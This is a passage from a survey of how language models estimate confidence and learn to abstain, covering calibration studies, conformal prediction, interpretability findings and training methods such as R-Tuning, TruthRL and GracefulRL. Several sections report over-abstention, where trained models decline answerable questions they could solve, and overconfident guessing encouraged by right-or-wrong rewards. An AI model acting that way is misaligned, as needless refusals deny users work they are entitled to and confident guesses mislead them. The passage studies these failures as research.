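*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports the confidence that models from six companies stated in their answers. Of the wrong answers, 72% came with a confidence of 80 or more, so a threshold of 80 would have accepted most of them. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90 or more, its average confidence was about 98, but it was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier of two conditions and slightly overconfident in the other, where the evidence was buried. No model abstained on any question, though the scoring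 gave them no incentive to.

Overconfidence is common but not universal. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 questions and found Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident on all four types of question. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. A developer therefore has to check the calibration of each model and can't reuse a correction made for its predecessor.

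### Asking the model to judge itself

Kadavath and colleagues tested two signals that have since become standard. The first, P(True), is the probability a model assigns to "True" when it is given a question and its own answer and must label the answer true or false. Models judged their answers better when they were also given several of their other attempts at the question.

The second signal, P(IK), short for "I know", needs only the question. The researchers had the model answer many questions, checked the answers, and trained an extra output to predict whether the model would get a question right. When trained on trivia, this output also partly predicted which maths and programming questions the model could answer, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated there. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document containing the answer, although the training questions had come without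 documents. This is close to the signal that answer triggering needs, which depends on the material as well as the question.

Newer tests of P(True) have had mixed results. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), switching from stated confidence to P(True) cut the share of wrong answers with high confidence from 88.5% to 39.7%. But the average gap between confidence and accuracy hardly changed, from 0.357 to 0.340, apparently because P(True) also lowered confidence in right answers.

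Models are overconfident partly because they favour their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presented the same answers either as the model's own or as the user's. Models gave some wrong answers a confidence near zero when these were presented as the user's, but up to 60% when they were presented as the model's own. It may therefore help to present an answer as someone else's before asking the model to judge it.

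The signals don't all measure a single underlying belief. In the conversations that *Not One Belief* (2026) examined, P(True) was good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. It barely moved when the user repeated the question, and changed mainly when the user contradicted the answer. Stated confidence drifted, mostly in one small model and mostly because the conversation had gone on longer. A system therefore can't simply reuse one signal's threshold for another.

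It is also doubtful that a model has special access to what it knows. Kadavath and colleagues found that two similar models were each somewhat better at predicting their own success than the other's. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no such advantage for two models of about 70 billion parameters. The stronger model better predicted which answers were right, whichever model gave them. If that result holds more widely, P(True) mostly measures how plausible an answer looks to a capable reader, and a developer could use a separate, stronger model to judge the answers.

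Leading models still have difficulty predicting whether they will succeed at a task before they start it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested this on programming and other tasks, and found that several models learned to reduce their overconfidence but none eliminated it. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to estimate the chance for each. For the 87 conjectures that remained after exclusions, the estimates averaged 61.7%, which would mean about 54 solutions, but the model found 9.

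Even so, the estimates had an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use the estimates to decide which problems to try first, but should treat a rating of 75% or higher as roughly a one-in-four chance. The model's overconfidence is probably greater here than it would be on someone else's list, because a model that picks its most promising problems will also pick the ones it overrates most.

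### A set of answers with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction converts any of these signals into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. For a multiple-choice test with an acceptable error rate of 10%, a developer might start with 99 calibration questions whose answers are known. Each question gets a score equal to one minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct option.

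The developer sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as the cut-off, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose it is 0.62. For a new question, the system keeps every option whose score is no higher than that:

| Option | Probability | One minus probability | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.55 | Yes |
| B | 0.40 | 0.60 | Yes |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | No |
| D | 0.05 | 0.95 | No |

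Two options remain. A system that may give only one answer can treat this as a reason to abstain or to ask for a detail that would decide between A and B. If A had a probability of 0.80, it would be the only option left, and the system would answer.

The method works because the new question is drawn from the same source as the others. The score of its correct option is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 scores, so the chance that it lies above the cut-off is at most 10%. This holds even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate, though the sets are then larger and the system less useful.

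The guarantee is an average over many questions and many samples of calibration questions. The chance that the set contains the right answer can be below 90% for a particular question, and selective risk can exceed 10%. Suppose the set contains one option for 60 of 100 questions, which the system answers, and two options for the other 40. If the set misses the right option for ten questions, all among the 60, then 17% of the system's answers are wrong.

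The guarantee also fails if the new questions differ from the calibration questions, as they usually do once real users arrive. And it assumes that one of the options is correct. If none is, the model may still give 0.80 to a wrong option, and the system will then answer.

*Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to unanswerable questions by limiting how often a system interrupts answerable ones. Reasoning models write out their working before answering. That working often contains expressions of doubt, but the models answer anyway. The researchers' system counts phrases such as "impossible to determine" relative to the length of the text so far, and stops the model when they become too frequent. The researchers set the cut-off using only answerable problems, so that the system interrupts at most, say, 5% of those. Developers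 therefore don't have to foresee every way a question can be unanswerable. But the method doesn't guarantee how many unanswerable questions the system will catch. MedAbstain, a medical test described in a later section, also uses conformal prediction.

### A default that familiar names switch off

All these methods use only the words and probabilities that the model outputs. Researchers can also examine the internal activity that leads to an answer or an abstention.

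Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a study of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts. The researchers traced how some features strengthen or suppress others. They found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. If the question is about someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress the "can't answer" features and the model answers. The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't activate the "known entity" features, so the model replies that it lacks the information.

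To check that these features cause the behaviour, the researchers artificially activated the "known" features while asking which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model then answered quite consistently that he plays chess.

The same thing can happen without interference when the model recognises a name but has learned little else about the person. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he didn't write. Its "known" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. On this account, the switch responds to familiarity, which is only a rough guide to whether the model has learned the requested fact. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

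### When the push to abstain comes too late

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the same decision in ten small models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their questions included some that nobody can answer, unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, and MuSiQue questions with a supporting document removed.

Just before a model writes its first piece of text, it gives every possible piece a raw score. The researchers took the highest score of any piece that could begin an answer and subtracted the highest score of any piece that begins an abstention. A margin of zero or more predicts that the model will answer, and a negative margin predicts that it will abstain. These predictions matched what the models did in 97.6% of cases.

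The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.811. It still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst. The models' internal activity therefore contained information about answerability that their replies often didn't reflect.

To find the components responsible, the researchers gave each component of the model a dial and tuned the dials to widen the gap between the two kinds of question. They then pushed every dial towards "on" and, in a separate run, towards "off". The components whose dials resisted the push make up what they call the Commit-Abstain Circuit, typically about 5% of the model. Components that promote answering tend to be in earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining in later ones. Even when a model ended up abstaining, the net effect of the contributions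 was towards answering until about 80% of the way through its layers.

Amplifying one group or the other by up to three times changed the two error rates as follows:

| Intervention | Answers unanswerable questions | Abstains on answerable ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Amplify components that favour answering | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Amplify components that favour abstaining | 19.7% | 41.5% |

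This confirms that the components affect the decision, but each change reduces one kind of error and increases the other, much as moving a threshold would. The first group also has a stronger effect. Amplifying it tenfold almost eliminated needless abstention, while amplifying the second group a thousandfold still didn't stop the models from answering questions they shouldn't.

However, the names of the groups are a simplification. Removing the components that favour answering mostly made models less cautious, the opposite of what the name suggests. It changed 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. It also lowered the AUROC by 0.17 on average. These components evidently help to tell the two kinds of question apart, as well as pushing towards an answer.

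The researchers then trained a small separate network to classify, from the circuit's activity, whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the margin, and cut needless abstention from 32.0% to 12.7%. An existing detector that uses the model's activity more broadly was right about 79% of the time, so the information is not confined to this circuit.

In Anthropic's account, the model abstains by default, and familiarity switches this off. Nguyen and colleagues instead describe a model that builds up towards answering, which late corrections often fail to reverse. The two accounts may not conflict, since the models, questions and methods all differ, but nobody has yet shown how they fit together. In both, the model answers because one influence outweighs another, and the stronger influence can be a poor guide to whether an answer exists.

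### Reasoning past a flaw

Reasoning models have more opportunity to notice that a question can't be answered. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on maths problems that lacked a necessary condition or had some other flaw. The prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to such problems. On the harder of two problem sets, the weakest model gave that reply 16.9% of the time and the best 54.2%.

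The models failed in two ways. Some invented the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge that the problem never mentioned. Others kept returning to the flaw and ran out of space before reaching a conclusion. When one problem used an operation ⊗ without defining it, a model noted that information might be missing, but then guessed what the operation could be.

Liu and colleagues interrupted the models' reasoning at many points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had reasoned in circles, it correctly abstained at least once. Many interruptions give a model many chances to reply "I don't know", so this evidence is weaker than it sounds. The researchers therefore also asked why the problem was unanswerable. The models often identified the real flaw, but they could infer from the question that there was one.

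Their other test avoids both weaknesses. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether the problem it was working on had an answer. The classifier's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, and for most models it passed 80% by the end. The classifier might have picked up on clues in the altered problems, and the model may not use the information that the classifier extracts. Still, together with the results on the Commit-Abstain Circuit, this is good evidence that a model can contain a signal of unanswerability that does not control what it writes.

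A wrong answer to an unanswerable question therefore doesn't prove that the model failed to detect the problem, and better detection won't necessarily produce more abstention, because the signal also has to affect the output. Liu and colleagues used an external system that monitors the model's internal activity and steers it towards abstaining when the signal is strong. Abstention on the harder set rose from 16.9% to 60.9% in the weakest model and from 54.2% to 78.2% in the best, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by less than two percentage points in both. The alternative is to train the model further so that it abstains without a monitor.

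## Training a language model to say it does not know

Fine-tuning a model only on questions paired with right answers can make it worse at abstaining. Every example has an answer, even when the model never learned the fact, so the model practises answering but never declining. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B this way on CRAG, a set of factual questions. Answering from memory, the model got 40% of the test questions right and 45% wrong before fine-tuning, and abstained on the rest. Afterwards it got 29% right and 71% wrong, and never abstained.

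### Relabelling the questions a model gets wrong

R-Tuning, a method from Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), gives a language model the practice it lacks in saying it does not know. The model first answers every training question, and a program compares its answers with the correct ones. Suppose the model correctly names Paul as the writer of Second Corinthians but wrongly calls Christoph Schlingensief a painter. The program puts the first question into a "certain" set and the second into an "uncertain" set.

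The researchers then write the fine-tuning examples. In the main version, they keep the correct answer to each question and add a second question after it, "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" The reply is "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain set. The fine-tuned model answers new questions in the same two steps. A developer can combine the probability it gives to being sure with the probability of its answer to get a confidence score, then apply a threshold to that score.

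Zhang, Diao and colleagues tested R-Tuning on early LLaMA models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, measuring how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons, half of them on subjects that were not in the training questions. Most gains were small, and the three above ten points all came from the largest model. They also tried a version that sorts the questions without known answers. The model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers are labelled "I am unsure". This version generally worked a little better.

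A simpler variant replaces the answer to every uncertain question with "I don't know". Later researchers mostly use this variant, and "R-Tuning" refers to it from here on. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies it to models that answer using retrieved documents.

### How relabelling leads to over-abstention

Wei and colleagues used R-Tuning to train Llama-3.1-8B on the CRAG questions, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Before the training, the model solved 83.0% of these problems and abstained on 0.7%. Afterwards, it solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%.

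R-Tuning can also make a model abstain too rarely. When the model had search results to read, it got 48% of CRAG questions right and abstained on 18.5%. On MuSiQue's multi-fact questions, it got only 14% right but abstained on 17.3%, so its abstention rate hardly changed even though the questions were harder.

One likely cause is that all the relabelled questions have the same target answer. A model can reduce its training loss by making "I don't know" more probable for every question, without learning which questions call for it. The weaker the model, the more questions get this target. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a small model missed about half of a set of medical exam questions, and "I don't know" made up about 60% of the answers at the fine-tuning stage. The researchers blame this for the model's later failure to recover.

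The labels are also crude. If the model answers each training question only once, whether a question it gets right half the time is relabelled is a matter of luck. Wei and colleagues had the model answer each question 256 times and relabelled it only if every answer was wrong, so the model was still trained to answer questions it had got right just once. This may be why their version abstained so rarely with search results. Whichever rule developers use, the labels describe the model as it was before fine-tuning.

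### Tracing abstention to single examples

Only some of the instructions in general fine-tuning sets relate to abstention. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, looked for those examples in the training data of four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They collected 300 questions that call for abstention, mostly ones with no known answer or a false premise, and paired them with abstaining replies. They then used influence functions, which estimate how the trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more, to rank every example by how much it should raise or lower the probability of those replies.

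One of the examples ranked as helpful was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, answered with a refusal because Alice is fictional. In one ranked as harmful, the question was whether two pieces of music, "Luxaeterna" and "Shambala", were similar "or not something you know?", and the reply confidently described what they had in common.

Luo and colleagues tried deleting the harmful examples and counting the helpful ones twice, retraining each model from the start, but the effects were weak and sometimes went the wrong way. Rewriting the replies worked much better. The models abstained on more unanswerable questions when the selected examples, 2.5% of the data, were given abstaining replies, and on fewer when the new replies encouraged answering. Rewriting the same number of random examples had smaller effects.

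Choosing which replies to rewrite also had a narrower effect than rewriting them at random. The gains were largest for questions with no known answer and questions with false premises, the two kinds Luo and colleagues had targeted. Random rewriting spread its gains more widely, which looks more like a general reluctance to answer. They found no systematic loss of accuracy or abstention precision. A developer who wants to avoid over-abstention may therefore do better to rewrite a few well-chosen replies than to relabel every question the model missed.

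### The hallucination tax

Most leading models also go through reinforcement learning. A program or another model scores the model's attempts at problems, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For maths and programming, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so it favours guessing, as right-or-wrong grading does.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how reinforcement finetuning affects abstention. They trained four open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, instructing them to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer. Abstention on unanswerable questions fell in all four. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, abstained on 30% of unanswerable word problems before the training and 8% after it.

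To fix this, the researchers added unsolvable problems to the training. They had OpenAI's o3-mini create these by altering solvable problems, for instance by deleting a condition. In one original problem, consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 are written on a blackboard. Someone erases one, the average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The altered version doesn't say that the numbers start with 1, which leaves too many possibilities. A model with ordinary training assumed that there had been 18 numbers and answered 37. A model trained with some unsolvable problems responded that neither the first number nor the count was known, and abstained.

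For an unsolvable problem, the reward is 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for any other reply. The table shows the effect of replacing 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary training and the second is for training that includes unsolvable problems.

| Model | Abstains on unanswerable word problems | Abstains on unanswerable factual questions | Right on MATH-500 | Right on AMC 2023 |
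|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |

The smallest model hardly learned to abstain until 30% of the training problems were unsolvable. Making 1% of them unsolvable barely helped any model, and making 50% unsolvable lowered Llama's average accuracy on solvable problems from 36% to 25%. About 13% of the altered training problems that the researchers checked were not properly unanswerable.

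Because the training contained only maths, Shi and colleagues take the third column as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge in general. But all the answerable questions in their tests were maths problems too. A model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100% in that column. The R-Tuned model that stopped answering school maths problems shows that this can happen, so the 99% is hard to interpret without results on answerable factual questions.

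The model also has no incentive to abstain when a solvable problem is too hard for it, because abstaining and answering wrongly both earn a reward of 0.

### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

A model that has learned to write "I don't know" may have no idea what is wrong with the question. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, give the example of a problem that defines a number x and asks for x² + y without ever mentioning y. A useful reply would say that y is undefined. Their reward therefore pays separately for the explanation:

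| Reply | Solvable problem | Unsolvable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", right explanation | −1 | 1 |

A small language model judges whether the explanation matches a reference. Every reply can also earn 1 point for correct formatting.

The −1 penalty discourages needless abstention, so the model should abstain only when a problem is fairly likely to be unsolvable. For a model that gets 60% of solvable problems right, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering only if the chance that the problem is unsolvable is above about 62%, or about 84% if the model can't explain why it is unsolvable.

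Liang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 4,600 worked replies from a larger model, then applied reinforcement learning to the altered maths problems of Shi and colleagues and their solvable originals. About 30% of the problems in this stage were unsolvable. The test has about 2,900 questions, mostly from parts of AbstentionBench:

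| Version | Right on answerable | Abstains on answerable | Abstains on unanswerable | Abstains and explains correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Five examples in the prompt, no training | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Fine-tuning only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Training without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
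| DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model | 78.6% | 8.5% | 52.2% | 46.5% |

Abstain-R1 abstained on more of the unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1 did, and its accuracy on answerable questions rose by 8.4 points. But training without unanswerable questions raised that accuracy by 18.7 points, so learning to abstain seems to have reduced the gain by about ten points. The model also declines a fifth of the questions it should answer.

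In the second row, putting five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, achieved most of the improvement in abstention without any training. The test also draws on the same groups of questions as the fine-tuning data. On Abstain-QA, a benchmark not used in training, abstention on unanswerable questions rose only from 30.0% to 40.1%.

The penalty for needless abstention was important. Without it, the model abstained on 82.4% of unanswerable questions but also on 36.2% of answerable ones. Replacing reinforcement learning with more fine-tuning had a similar but smaller effect, with the model abstaining on 78.4% of unanswerable questions and 24.1% of answerable ones.

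### Three rewards instead of two

The methods of Shi and colleagues and of Liang and colleagues require a label for each training problem saying whether it is answerable. TruthRL, by Wei and colleagues, does not need these labels. Its reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. By the rule for choosing a threshold, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Like the 2017 group-level loss for sentence selection, this reward distinguishes abstaining from answering wrongly.

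The model attempts each question several times, and training compares the attempts with one another. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Replies with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a model attempts a hard question eight times and is right once, wrong five times and abstains twice:

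| Reply | Attempts | Two-way reward | Advantage | Three-way reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | 2.65 | 1 | 2.12 |
| Abstains | 2 | −1 | −0.38 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Wrong | 5 | −1 | −0.38 | −1 | −0.71 |

Training with the two-way reward discourages abstentions exactly as much as wrong answers, while training with the three-way reward encourages abstentions on this question. On an easy question with five right answers and one wrong one, the three-way reward would give an abstention an advantage of −0.71, so training would discourage it.

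Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG. These are Llama's results on the CRAG test questions with search results:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on right answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward (TruthRL) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

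Compared with the two-way reward, TruthRL halved the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points. But averaged over four datasets, right answers fell by 7.8 percentage points and wrong answers by 28.9. If a right answer earns 1 point, TruthRL therefore scores higher on average when a wrong answer loses more than about 0.27 points.

TruthRL also transferred better than R-Tuning. The model trained with TruthRL abstained on 24% of questions in CRAG and 69% in the much harder MuSiQue, while R-Tuning's rate stayed at about 18%. On school maths, the TruthRL model abstained on 2.7% of problems and solved 84.6%, slightly more than before training. It abstained on 84.5% of a set of CRAG questions that almost no method got right.

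TruthRL still caused some over-abstention. When Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory, it got 28.6% of questions right on average after training with the two-way reward, but only 18.6% with TruthRL. The model could evidently have produced many of the answers it withheld.

Wei and colleagues also tried giving 1 point for abstaining on questions that the model had never got right in 256 attempts. This made the results slightly worse. They suspect that the labels went out of date as the model learned, which is also a weakness of R-Tuning.

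### Scaling the reward by the model's own attempts

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that TruthRL's fixed reward of 0 for abstaining treats all questions as equally difficult. Their method estimates difficulty from p, the share of right answers among the attempts that gave an answer, and adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of every abstention. In the example with eight attempts, p is 1/6, so an abstention's advantage rises from 0.71 to 1.37. On the easy question, p is 5/6 and the advantage falls from −0.71 to −1.37.

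TruthRL compares each reply with the others in its group, so its advantages already depend on difficulty, which the argument does not account for. Under TruthRL, an abstention has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, and TIAR's correction is positive in exactly the same cases. TIAR therefore strengthens TruthRL's existing incentives without changing the 50% threshold for abstaining.

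TIAR and TruthRL unsurprisingly perform about equally well. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 656 CRAG questions and tested them on AbstentionBench. They report abstention F1, which combines abstention precision and recall, for one dataset from each of the benchmark's six scenarios. Averaged over the six datasets, TIAR scored 78.2 and TruthRL 77.8 with Llama, while TIAR scored 85.3 and TruthRL 86.0 with Qwen. Accuracy rose or fell by at most about three points on any dataset.

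According to the paper's summary, TIAR had the best F1 in five of six categories. That count seems to include any category where TIAR came first or tied for first using either of the two models. With Llama, TIAR beat TruthRL on 17 of the benchmark's 31 datasets, about what chance would give. Each result comes from a single training run. Adding only 0.3 times the correction led to worse performance than adding all of it or none, which suggests that differences between runs are at least as large as the method's effect.

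### Changing the reward for abstaining

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, a developer can set the model's confidence threshold for answering by changing the reward for abstaining. Wei and colleagues tried rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 with Llama on CRAG, which imply thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. The model abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions, respectively.

Jha and colleagues ran a wider comparison with two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B. They used multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, a dataset drawn from medical entrance exams. Each question had "I don't know" as a fifth option. Each cell shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

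| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Granite's abstention rate jumps from 7% to 78% between two neighbouring rows, probably because of its accuracy before training. A model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would do best to answer everything when its overall accuracy was above the threshold and nothing when it was below. Before training, Granite was right 47% of the time, which is between the second and third thresholds. Qwen was right 68% of the time, above all four thresholds, and its abstention rate rose gradually.

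Granite did a little better than that, since 71% of the few answers it gave in the third row were right. Some of these would have been worth giving even at a threshold of 65%, but training stopped Granite from giving them too. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

The method failed in another way on MATH, a set of competition problems with open answers. Before training, Granite abstained on 0.03% of these problems. Reinforcement learning can only encourage replies that the model sometimes produces, and with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, Granite never learned to abstain. It did learn to solve more problems, and after training it got 66% right and 34% wrong.

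To get the model to start abstaining, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned it with "I don't know" as the answer to a random 30% of the training questions. After reinforcement learning, this version got 35% right and 26% wrong. The researchers point out that errors halved compared with the original model. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, though, right answers fell by 31 percentage points and wrong ones by 8. Starting from R-Tuning was worse still, with 21% right and 34% wrong. The random labels probably worked better than R-Tuning's informed labels because there were fewer random ones.

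### Stating the level of caution in the prompt

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, explain why training can end with a model that always abstains. Early on, the model may succeed so rarely that abstaining brings more reward than trying, so training makes abstention more likely. Once the model abstains almost every time, it produces almost no right answers to learn from, and the adjustments to the model shrink towards zero. The model stays stuck even if it could have learned to solve many of the problems.

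They demonstrated this in a maze where a small network could head for a distant goal or take a short, safe passage to an exit. Reaching the goal earned 1, the exit earned c, and hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0. When c was 0.1, standard training led the network to ignore the exit. When c was 0.3 or higher, the network soon took the exit every time.

Language models have the same three outcomes, with abstaining as the exit. The threshold implied by these rewards is simply c. But Arora and colleagues don't train on the average reward. Their method, GracefulRL, increases this quantity instead:

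(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(1 − probability of error)

The first logarithm falls without limit as success becomes rarer, which always pushes the model strongly away from constant abstention. In one test with c at 0.4, standard training made Qwen3-1.7B-Base abstain on every training problem. With GracefulRL, the model solved 21% and abstained on 58%.

The researchers then trained single models to handle five levels of caution. Each maths problem came with a sentence that described the level for that value of c in words, without stating a penalty or a percentage. For c = 0 the sentence was "Be very optimistic and always attempt an answer, even if you are unsure", and for c = 0.8 it was an instruction to be careful and avoid guessing.

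On problems from the AIME, an American maths competition, changing from the most optimistic sentence to the most careful one cut Qwen3-4B-Base's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, but lowered the share of problems it solved by only 3.1 percentage points. If the model never abstained with the optimistic sentence, then with the careful one it solved about 18% of problems and abstained on about 73%.

By that estimate, about two-thirds of the careful answers were right, less than the 80% that a threshold of 0.8 would require. If each abstention scored 0.8, the model would have done slightly better by never answering. The GracefulRL formula partly explains this shortfall. Suppose c is 0.8 and a model is right half the time when it answers a certain question. Under the average reward, it should never answer, but the GracefulRL formula is highest when it answers 40% of the time. The method therefore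 protects against collapse by allowing some guesses below the threshold.

The caution carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, average abstention F1 was 0.472 at c = 0.2 and 0.677 at c = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a general assistant of the same size.

In one case, rewarding a model for stopping safely also made it win more often. The model learned to play Minesweeper, where uncovering a mine loses the game and leaving the board unfinished counts as a safe stop. With the stopping reward c set to 0.5, the model won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. Without that reward, it won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. The extra mine hits came mostly late in the game, when a risky move was the only way left to earn any reward.

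### Training for accuracy and abstaining afterwards

All these methods change how a model answers as well as when it abstains, so a lower error rate doesn't prove that the model has become better at abstaining. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separate these effects by comparing each trained model with a system that applies a threshold to the untrained model's answers, with the threshold set so that both have the same coverage.

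Training a model to abstain can lower its selective risk, the share of its given answers that are wrong, without making it better at choosing when to abstain. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. A threshold withholds 30 of its answers, 24 of them wrong, which leaves 16 wrong answers among 70 and a selective risk of 23%. A model trained to abstain also declines 30 questions, 24 of which the original model got wrong. On the 70 it answers, it corrects 6 of the original mistakes and makes 2 new ones, so it gives 12 wrong answers and its selective risk is 17%. The improvement comes entirely from better answers, because both methods decline the same number of questions that the original model got wrong.

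The researchers found roughly this for TruthRL, using three models and three sets of factual questions. Of the questions on which TruthRL abstained, the original model had got 84.3% wrong. When they used word probabilities to choose which answers to withhold, only 59.5% of the withheld answers were wrong. With semantic entropy, 84.6% were wrong, nearly the same as for TruthRL, but TruthRL still answered better.

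They therefore propose Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select (TAPS), which trains a model only to answer correctly, with the two-way reward, and then applies a threshold to its confidence. The confidence comes from a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right. The table gives average selective risk, comparing the systems in each row at the same coverage. UCPO is another reinforcement-learning method, designed to keep abstention rates from collapsing.

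| Method for training abstention | Its selective risk | Original model with a threshold | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a threshold applied to a model with no extra training. TruthRL came closer to TAPS. Across the three abstention rewards the researchers tried with TruthRL, TAPS's risk was 1.5 percentage points lower on average, and TAPS did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The average advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, where TAPS's risk was about 5 points lower. On the other two models, its risk was 0.3 points higher.

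The stronger argument for TAPS is that a developer can change its coverage at any time by moving the threshold. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, its coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. In the ninth, Llama answered more questions when abstaining earned a higher reward. Wei and colleagues had found a clear effect in the expected direction, and Jha and colleagues a drastic one, so the reward is at best an unreliable way to set how often a model abstains. Adding a threshold to a model that already abstains can only lower its coverage, because the threshold can't recover answers the model declined to give.

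GracefulRL weakens this argument because one trained model can adjust its caution when the prompt changes. Arora and colleagues also found that the trained model solved more problems, with fewer errors, than a model that used a threshold. But their threshold used the confidence a model stated in words after being trained to state it accurately. TAPS did best with a probe, which was also the signal that remained most reliable after accuracy training. The two papers have only small models in common, and neither tests GracefulRL against TAPS.

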